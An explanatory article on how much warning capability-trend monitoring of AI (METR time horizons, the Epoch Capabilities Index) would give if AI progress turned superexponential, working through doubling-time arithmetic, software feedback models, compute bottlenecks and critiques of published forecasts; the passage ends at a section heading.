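# How much warning trend monitoring gives if AI progress becomes superexponential

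## What trend monitoring measures and what counts as warning

Trend monitoring in AI means scoring each new AI system on the same scale as its predecessors and fitting a curve through the scores. Evaluators and forecasters extend the curve to estimate when AI systems will reach capabilities that companies and governments should prepare for. The usual curve is an exponential, in which capability doubles at a fixed interval. It has worked fairly well for several years. But AI systems now do part of AI research, and if their help speeds it up, each doubling may take less time than the one before, which is superexponential growth. Dates estimated from the exponential would then be too late, and anyone who relied on them would have less time to respond than they planned for.

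The possibility of superexponential AI progress drew wide attention in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast, mostly because of AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the alarm that followed and the complaint that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

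### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates task length to the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses GPT-5 as its example, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that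 take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the system runs. The system is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A system with a two-hour horizon cannot do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them. The people who set the times also had no prior familiarity with the tasks, much like a new hire.

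METR has since tried to test a wider range of tasks. It published an update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. One of the judgment tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models do much better on the checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on these at about one human work week.

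The benchmark may overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A critical essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success the benchmark-style horizon is 33 times the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI. If that gap is constant, the trend is still usable, because dividing every point by 33 doesn't change the doubling time and only makes every date about five doublings later. If the gap is growing, as the essay also argues, the benchmark overstates the pace of progress as well as the level, which is a more serious problem for trend monitoring.

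The other common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), avoids the problem that models eventually max out any single test. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the index, which combines results from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's documentation) into one score per model. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, and that the steepness of the curve depends on the benchmark. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate all the difficulties and capabilities together and compare two models from different years that share no useful test.

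The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20 points between those two models correspond to about four doublings, or a horizon about 16 times as long. Steady exponential growth in time horizon therefore looks like a straight line on the ECI, and acceleration looks like a line that gets steeper. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, and the November finding rests largely on it. METR put the AECI's slope since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier slope, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

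### From a doubling time to a date

The doubling time is how long a measure of capability takes to double at its current rate of growth. While it holds steady, a forecast is one line of arithmetic:

months until the target = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ current level)

The logarithm counts doublings. OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. A popular target is one month of human work, about 167 working hours, which is 91 times longer, or 6.5 doublings. METR found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach one month about 46 months after o3, in early 2029. With a doubling time of four months, which Kokotajlo adopted in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* he wrote with Lifland and Halstead, it would take 26 months, until mid-2027.

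Published forecasts also extrapolate from past trends. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projects that AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2030 if the long-run trend continues, or in 2027 if the faster recent trend does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes a still faster doubling time of about three months and projects that AI will reach tasks of several months by mid-2028.

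All of these treat the doubling time as a constant. METR does so because an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That was a good reason in March 2025, but the fit is not much evidence about a change that began afterwards.

The table compares a constant six-month doubling time with a case in which the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

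| Doubling | Capability relative to the start | Month reached, constant doublings | Length of doubling when each is 20% shorter (months) | Month reached, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4× | 12 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 8× | 18 | 3.8 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 16× | 24 | 3.1 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 32× | 30 | 2.5 | 20.2 |

Five doublings take 30 months if the doubling time stays constant and about 20 months if it shrinks with each doubling. Most of that difference comes after the second doubling, when the accelerating case is only five weeks ahead of the constant one. By the fifth, it is almost ten months ahead.

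### The accounting

Onset is the date at which doublings begin to shorten. In the table it is month 0, the start of the last doubling that takes the full six months. The critical level is the capability or pace of progress by which a response must be in force. The time between the two is all the time there is, and two delays eat into it. Detection delay is the time from onset until the data distinguish acceleration from the old trend. Reporting delay is the time from measurement until those who must act know the result. Warning time is what remains, counted from the day decision-makers know of the acceleration to the critical level:

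warning time = time from onset to critical level − detection delay − reporting delay

Response time is the time from the decision to act until the action takes effect. Warning is sufficient only if warning time exceeds response time.

In a hypothetical case, the critical level is the 32× in the table, which is reached 20 months after onset. Evaluators need 12 months to be sure that progress has accelerated, and their result takes 2 more months to reach a government. The warning time is therefore 6 months. If the government responds with a rule that takes 9 months to come into force, the rule takes effect 3 months after the critical level is reached. An official still relying on the old trend in month 14 would think that 16 months remained rather than 6. Warning time can also be negative, which means that the critical level is reached before anyone in a position to act has heard of the acceleration.

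Reporting delays reduce the warning that trend monitoring gives. One METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be significant. Its public chart also covers only public models, whereas Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first. Those internal systems would be the ones speeding up AI research. A company may therefore have months more warning of an acceleration than a legislature has.

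Comparing warning time with response time also assumes that decision-makers choose a response on the first day, which is optimistic. Warning time starts when they know about the change, but response time starts only when they make that choice. Any weeks they spend arguing about whether the trend has really changed use up warning time.

### Choosing the critical level

Nobody can calculate a warning time without first choosing a critical level, and the choice depends on what the response is supposed to protect.

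One candidate is progress at ten times today's rate. Chan and colleagues calculate that a year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks, less time than most institutions need to hold a consultation. They estimate that progress could reach this pace about a year and a half after AI systems fully automate AI research, with each doubling of software quality taking about 76% as long as the last. They caution that the estimate relies on limited historical data and leaves out possible bottlenecks such as computing power.

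Another candidate is an AI system that can do all AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They expect it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. This level makes sense if the response is meant to keep people able to oversee the research, because a company that reaches it has little practical need for them. On Chan and colleagues' numbers, full automation comes about 17 months before the tenfold pace, so a government that picks it has that much less warning.

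Neither candidate corresponds to an agreed number on METR's scale or on Epoch's, so forecasters have to guess the number, and their guesses change. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought necessary for an "automated coder" (an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it) from 3 years to 1. That threefold reduction is 1.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling brings the date forward by more than six months, even though AI is improving no faster. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. An error in the critical level can easily be larger than the warning time, so a careful estimate should use more than one level.

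### Why steeper curves are harder to catch in time

At month 10.8 in the table, the end of the second doubling, capability is 4 times its starting level. The old trend would have put it at 3.5 times, so the acceleration shows up as a lead of about 15%. Measurements are far coarser than that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That is an extreme case, since the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By month 10.8, 54% of the time to the 32× level has passed.

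If each doubling takes 40% less time than the last, five doublings take just under 14 months, and 69% of that time has passed by the end of the second. The central worry about trend monitoring is that the steeper the curve, the more of the available time passes before its shape becomes visible.

Steeper acceleration leaves less warning if evaluators need a fixed number of doublings to recognise it, or a fixed number of months because new models and evaluations arrive on a human calendar. The effect is weaker if they watch for a lead of a given size, because a steeper curve pulls away from the old trend sooner. If they recognise acceleration once capability is twice what the old trend predicts, and the pace is steady within each doubling (a simplification), recognition comes about 85% of the way to the critical level of 32×, whether each doubling takes 20%, 40% or 50% less time than the last.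 The remaining time still shrinks because the whole period is shorter, leaving about 2.8, 2.2 and 1.6 months respectively, before any reporting delay. If each doubling takes only 10% less time than the last, capability reaches the critical level before it is ever twice the old trend, but only five months earlier than the old trend would have reached it.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits at least seven forms to capability data, ranging from a constant rate of progress to several kinds of acceleration. An estimate of warning time therefore has to begin with the choice of a growth model in which doublings shorten. The model gives the time between onset and the critical level. Subtracting the estimated detection and reporting delays from that time gives the warning time, which can then be compared with the response time.

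## Choosing a growth model in which doublings shorten

Many different curves are superexponential, so a forecaster who expects acceleration needs a rule for how long each coming doubling will take before they can predict dates. The simplest rule is a fixed doubling ratio, q, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The accelerating case in the earlier table had a q of 0.8. Growth is exponential when q is 1 and slower than exponential when q is above 1.

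Forecasters have two reasons for expecting a q below 1. The first is that AI may speed up AI research. The second is that long tasks may resemble each other. A system that can work reliably for a month may need little extra skill to work for two, so its time horizon would double faster even if research continued at its old pace. Some forecasts combine the two reasons, but the evidence for each is different, and only the first would cause runaway progress in AI as a whole.

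### The software feedback model

The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965: a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Recent models focus on software because new chips take years to develop and manufacture, while a company can start using a better AI system for research almost immediately. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call the result a software intelligence explosion, meaning runaway AI progress on a fixed stock of computing hardware.

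The usual equation comes from economics, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI research in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how good and how fast they are. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed, and if λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year, but if β is positive, that percentage shrinks as the easy ideas run out.

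While people do all the research, E depends on hiring, and better software doesn't enlarge the team. Full automation changes this. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting that into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

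The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r is 1, growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too little research labour to sustain the growth rate, so progress slows.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates λ and β for three areas of AI research. Its central values average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. When software quality doubles, the automated workforce doubles, and its research output rises by a factor of 2^1.40, or 2.64. But the next doubling needs 2^1.01, or 2.01, times as much output as the last. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2.64 ÷ 2.01, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. In general, each doubling takes q = 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

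The 76% figure relies on a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. That is hard to believe. Ho and Whitfill call estimates like this unrealistic, attribute them to the shortage of data, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β alone. The ratio may be enough to decide whether growth accelerates at all, but not to estimate warning time, because q depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, the most that this kind of model normally allows, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. If λ is 0.5, each takes 91% as long, an acceleration that monitors would struggle to see.

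The step E = kA holds exactly when all software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI systems. Progress that reduces the compute needed to train them leads to smarter researchers, not more of them, so the model has to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling headcount. Nobody knows whether it is. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably do little for the world, whereas one step up in intelligence might be worth far more than doubling the staff.

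Jones's equation also has no limit on how much research can happen at the same time. Under the equation, an enormous number of researchers would make software progress almost instantaneous, but real experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Economists tested the equation on economies that grow by a few percent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion the inputs would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation is a reasonable guide to whether growth speeds up or slows down after automation, but a poor guide to how fast progress becomes at the extreme.

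### How large r is

To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill compared how fast research effort grew with how fast software improved. As a proxy for research effort, they counted the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling. They took the rate of software improvement in each area from existing estimates. If software quality doubled more often than research effort did, r is above 1.

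The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only language models have a 90% interval entirely above 1. For language models, the area that matters most here, the estimate is 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21). For computer vision it is 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), and the interval for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71.

Papers are a crude measure of research effort, since much of an AI company's work is training models and is never published. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. On a continuously compounded scale, the company's spending on computing power grew at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while training efficiency in language models improved at about 1.1. With a weight of two-thirds on computing power and one-third on staff, research effort grew at about 1.15 a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. The two methods therefore give values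 of r on opposite sides of the threshold.

There is good reason to think that the estimates of r are too high. The estimates all come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, and some software advances help only at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only in large training runs. If rising computing power produced part of what looks like software progress, r would be lower with a fixed stock of hardware, which is the condition that defines a software intelligence explosion.

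Other omissions lower the estimate of r instead. Most estimates cover only the first, most expensive stage of training and leave out later fine-tuning and the tools that developers build around a model. OpenAI's researchers also borrow ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Counting the universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and so raise r.

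There is no reliable estimate of the size of any of these biases. Forecasters can defend an r of 0.8 or of 1.8 with the same data, so they can't use the feedback model to determine whether doublings will shorten. The model is more useful for working out what follows if doublings do shorten.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Automated researchers still need computing power to run experiments. If a company had ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a standard production function, a formula that relates inputs to output.

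The two versions give opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu found that labour and computing power were substitutes when they assumed that experiments of any size are equally useful, so a larger workforce could make up for a shortage of chips. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the two were very strong complements, and a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop whatever the value of r. More efficient algorithms don't prevent this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion.

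The main question is therefore how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues observe that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at full scale takes as much computing power as a frontier training run, which is more than most organisations have. This possible need for full-scale testing seems to be the best objection to the feedback model, and data from outside the companies won't settle it.

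In a middle case between the two versions, labour can always add something but adds less when computing power stands still. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output, so in this case r has to be cut to a third of its value. The language-model estimate then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and every other central estimate falls below 1 too. Even the top of the language-model interval falls from 3.21 to only 1.07.

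A bottleneck can also take effect only after a period of acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which a parameter ρ measures how well labour can replace computing power, and negative values mean that it replaces it poorly. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2 but only about 3 at ρ = −0.6. Someone whose critical level is progress at ten times today's rate would therefore still face the danger at ρ = −0.2, but not at ρ = −0.6. One objection to low ceilings is that the ratio of researchers to chips has already varied by orders of magnitude, and neither has become a hard limit so far.

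All of this concerns a future in which AI does the research alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as AI systems being able to accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Drawing on their analysis, Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for this, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

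The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the distance is much greater, with the loop 5 to 10 times too weak. A factor of 5 to 10 is only 2.3 to 3.3 doublings. If the loop's strength doubled every four months, as time horizons recently have on some estimates, it would close the gap in 9 to 13 months. There is little evidence that it grows that fast, but an estimate of the loop's current strength offers little reassurance without an estimate of how quickly that strength is changing.

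### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises a different part of the model, the assumption in Jones's equation that researchers are interchangeable. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli splits software quality into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the research output that a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

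Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If AI becomes ever cheaper to run but still can't do some essential tasks, people have to do them, and the project moves only as fast as they do. If AI learns to do every task but gets no cheaper, the company has to spread the same limited workforce of AI systems over more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1.

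Tadepalli estimates the efficiency version at 1.07 by dividing the growth of efficiency, about 0.92 a year continuously compounded, by the growth of research labour, about 0.86. His estimate for the capability version is much higher, at 3.45. It depends on how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do, so he estimated that rate from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the 96 METR tasks that professionals had timed. On his central assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Using METR's tasks this way is a bold step, because much of AI research is less tidy than they are.

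Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which if anything makes the figure too high. The model also counts research judgment better than any human's only as a gain in efficiency, which may make the figure too low. His firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two parts in 80% of draws. The pace of efficiency gains alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

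How far returns exceed 1 matters as much for warning time as whether they exceed it. In Tadepalli's model, the smaller of the two returns governs the long-run acceleration. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5%, compared with 31% on the averages that Chan and colleagues use. If the first doubling takes six months and the growth rate rises by 5% each time, software reaches 32 times its starting level in about 27 months, instead of 30 on the old trend. An intelligence explosion of this kind could be practically invisible in the data for two years, though it would also shorten the available time very little, at least at first.

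### Time horizons that get easier to double

The best-known forecast with shortening doublings is the one behind AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the scenario's dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that a company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast starts from METR's 80% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland put a 45% chance on exponential growth from there, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on something slower, while Jurkovic put 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

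Lifland and Jurkovic added the effect of AI speeding up AI research separately, so the 10% does not include it. They gave two main reasons for the shortening. First, METR's data showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months from 2024, half the long-run figure, although the recent figure rested on few data points. Second, for people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. They conceded that the second reason might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

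If q is fixed below 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − q. The equation therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. In AI 2027's case, the time is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the modeled time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

The choice of critical level affects the forecast date less on a superexponential curve than on an exponential one, because later doublings take less time. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about 10 years of work on METR's scale, and Jurkovic thought about six weeks. Before any other adjustment, capability reaches those levels after 37 and 29 months respectively on the superexponential curve, and after 73 and 45 months on the exponential. The 80-fold disagreement about the critical level therefore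 shifts the date by about eight months on the superexponential curve, compared with more than two years on the exponential. If the superexponential curve is wrong, that smaller gap makes the forecast look much firmer than it is.

A long critique by titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, centres on the fact that the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and on q. A simulation could therefore start from almost any time horizon and still produce superhuman coders within a few years. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely arrival date in mid-2026. Titotal also complained that the forecast didn't explain how the 10% was derived or give it a range of uncertainty, although it was among the numbers that most affected the results.

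The reasons given for the curve were not much stronger. If METR's doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.5, that could be the start of superexponential growth, but it could equally be a switch to a faster exponential or a temporary burst. METR itself had suggested that a new kind of training for long tasks might have given a one-time boost. titotal also thought that successive doublings were at least as likely to get harder as to get easier, because the internet has far more worked examples of one-week jobs than of one-year jobs for AI systems to learn from.

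Lifland accepted some of this. The forecasters said they would have given strong acceleration a much lower chance if AI had been starting from a lower horizon, so the 10% was a guess only about present-day systems. An update in May 2025 had already moved Lifland's median on this method from 2027 to 2029. The forecasters later found a separate coding error that had exaggerated how much AI helps research along the way and shifted the median of their other method by about nine months. They wrote in the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of titotal's points had been useful for a successor model with a substantially different structure.

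The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), relates the time horizon to effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software) instead of the calendar date used in the earlier curve. Accelerating research can therefore shorten the time between doublings even if their difficulty stays the same. A separate parameter sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. This is a clear improvement because a reader can switch off one cause of acceleration and keep the other. However, the assumption about difficulty matters as much as before. When a commenter set the parameter so that doublings get no easier, the model's automated coder did not arrive until 2042.

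AI Futures Project defends the assumption that doublings shorten by arguing that if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at a finite date. Another physicist objected in the comments that an AI needs only a horizon longer than any task a person could complete in a lifetime. The objection seems right. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, and a system that starts with a one-week horizon needs 11 doublings to get there. At a constant four months per doubling, that would take less than four years.

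A better argument comes from error recovery. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that a system which keeps noticing and correcting its mistakes can continue indefinitely, so beyond some point every doubling is easier than the one before. Suppose a system makes errors at a constant rate and corrects 90% of them, and the remaining 10% cause it to fail. If it learns to correct 95%, its failure rate halves and its time horizon doubles. To double the horizon again, it needs to correct only 97.5%. If the share it corrects rises by one percentage point a month, the first doubling takes 5 months, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Steady progress in this one skill therefore produces a q of 0.5.

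Redwood Research thinks that AI is already well into this regime on software tasks whose results are easy to check. It says much less about tasks that depend on judgment, where a system may not notice its mistakes. A shortening doubling time on METR's scale could therefore come from better error recovery on a narrow kind of work, without AI research speeding up. In that case, monitors who treated it as the start of an intelligence explosion would raise a false alarm.

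### Superexponential growth without a singularity

In the feedback model and in AI 2027's curve, growth faster than an exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on the choice of equation. If the speed of improvement were proportional to A × log A, for instance, doublings would keep shortening but A would be finite at every date. Ord finds this form plausible if the number of researchers sets the scale of progress and each of them benefits a little from having more colleagues. It covers only a narrow range of possibilities, though, and with slightly stronger returns A would again reach infinity at a finite date.

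Ord's more important point is that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. A person or AI system has to have an idea, test it and train a model with it before the improved model can contribute to the next step. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so capability can't become infinite within that period.

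A singularity therefore needs the generation time itself to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. If generations take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so capability never reaches infinity. If generation times shrink quickly enough, the gain per generation can be small, as long as capability keeps growing without limit. Ord proves that the two conditions are independent, so even enormous gains per generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

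Generation time is different from doubling time, although both can shrink when progress accelerates. Suppose that a new generation arrives every three months and that successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, while the generation time stays the same. This growth is superexponential, but it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. It would still be extremely dangerous, because each model would outclass its predecessor by a wider margin and people would have only three months to learn from it before the next arrived.

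Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a new method of making chips takes decades. Chan and colleagues report that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies may avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, and more efficient training can shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either can reduce generation time.

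If generation time reaches a floor while each generation improves capability by a constant factor, growth goes through four phases, which Ord numbers from zero:

- In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so growth is superexponential.
- In phase 2, generation time has reached its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate than in phase 0.
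- In phase 3, capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Doublings shorten only in phase 1, and the growth rate climbs more slowly towards the end of that phase, so no single value of q fits all of it. Ord considers the constant improvement per generation plausible but has no data to support it. If the improvement grew from one generation to the next, phase 2 would also be superexponential.

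The floor on doubling time affects warning time only if growth reaches the floor before the critical level. In the earlier example, doublings start at six months and shorten by 20% each time. A two-month floor doesn't affect the first five doublings, so capability still reaches 32 times its starting level after about 20 months. With a four-month floor, it takes about 23 months. A forecaster concerned with the 32× level can therefore mostly ignore the argument about singularities. That argument matters for much higher levels, where a faster exponential leaves some warning time and a singular curve leaves none.

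Ord also doubts that singular growth can be recognised from data. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the curve, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the equation. For example, if monthly growth rates went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten points a month, capability would never become infinite, although those first three rates look like an approach to a singularity. Small differences near the borderline between singular and non-singular growth lead to completely different futures, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

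The shape of a trend in AI capability also depends on the scale used to measure it. Computer chess has improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating of playing strength, but roughly exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the mean time between failures that engineers use for machines. The time horizon can become infinite when a system reaches 100% reliability on a fairly narrow set of tasks, even if the system is still less intelligent than a person. A second scale is therefore a useful check. If time horizons accelerate while the ECI keeps rising linearly, the likelier explanation is that long tasks are getting easier relative to short ones. If both accelerate, faster research becomes more plausible.

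### The one-off step

Progress can also speed up once and then stay at its new rate. The speed-up, s, is the current rate of progress divided by the rate before the acceleration began. In a one-off step, s rises above 1 and then stays constant. A new training method could cause this, as could AI assistance that makes researchers, say, 40% more productive and then improves no further. METR's data have already shown something like this. Tadepalli reports a doubling time of 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but 131 days when measured only from 2023, which makes s about 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic took the earlier signs of that change as evidence for a superexponential. A one-off step explains the two doubling times equally well and requires one fewer assumption.

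The next table shows how long the resemblance can last. In the step case, the first doubling takes six months and every later one takes 4.3 months. In the last column, each doubling is 20% shorter than the one before, down to a floor of two months. All figures are months from the start.

| Capability relative to the start | Constant six-month doublings | One-off step to 4.3 months | Each doubling 20% shorter | 20% shorter, with a two-month floor |
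|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4× | 12 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 8× | 18 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 32× | 30 | 23.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,024× | 60 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 30.2 |

If the pace is steady within each doubling, the step and accelerating curves stay within about 8% of each other until month 14.6, which is too close for current measurements to distinguish. An evaluator could be quite sure by then that progress was faster than the old trend and still not know whether it would speed up again. METR's November finding that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled is ambiguous in the same way, because a single ratio is consistent with a step, a feedback loop in its early stages, or a feedback loop about to be slowed by a shortage of chips.

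This uncertainty matters more when the critical level is higher. At month 14.6, 32× is between 5.6 and 8.6 months away, and someone concerned about that level would be wise to prepare for the shorter time in any case. The range for 1,024× is 12 to 30 months, and a government that could pass a law in 30 months might well fail to in 12.

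## Calculating the time left once growth accelerates

The feedback model and the AI 2027 curve are based on different reasons for acceleration, but both can be written with a constant q, which makes the time left simple to calculate.

Ord recounts an early version of this calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the research that makes computers faster. Whenever computing speed doubled, the AI researchers would work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months. The total time would never exceed four years, no matter how many doublings followed.

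The same sum works for any q below 1. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

T = D + Dq + Dq² + Dq³ + …

Multiplying every term by q gives the same series without its first term, so T − qT = D, and therefore

T = D ÷ (1 − q)

In Solomonoff's case, this is 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 years. T is the time from onset to the formal limit, the date when the equation reaches infinity. Something would stop the growth before then, but the limit is a useful date to count back from.

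### Why a doubled pace means half the time has gone

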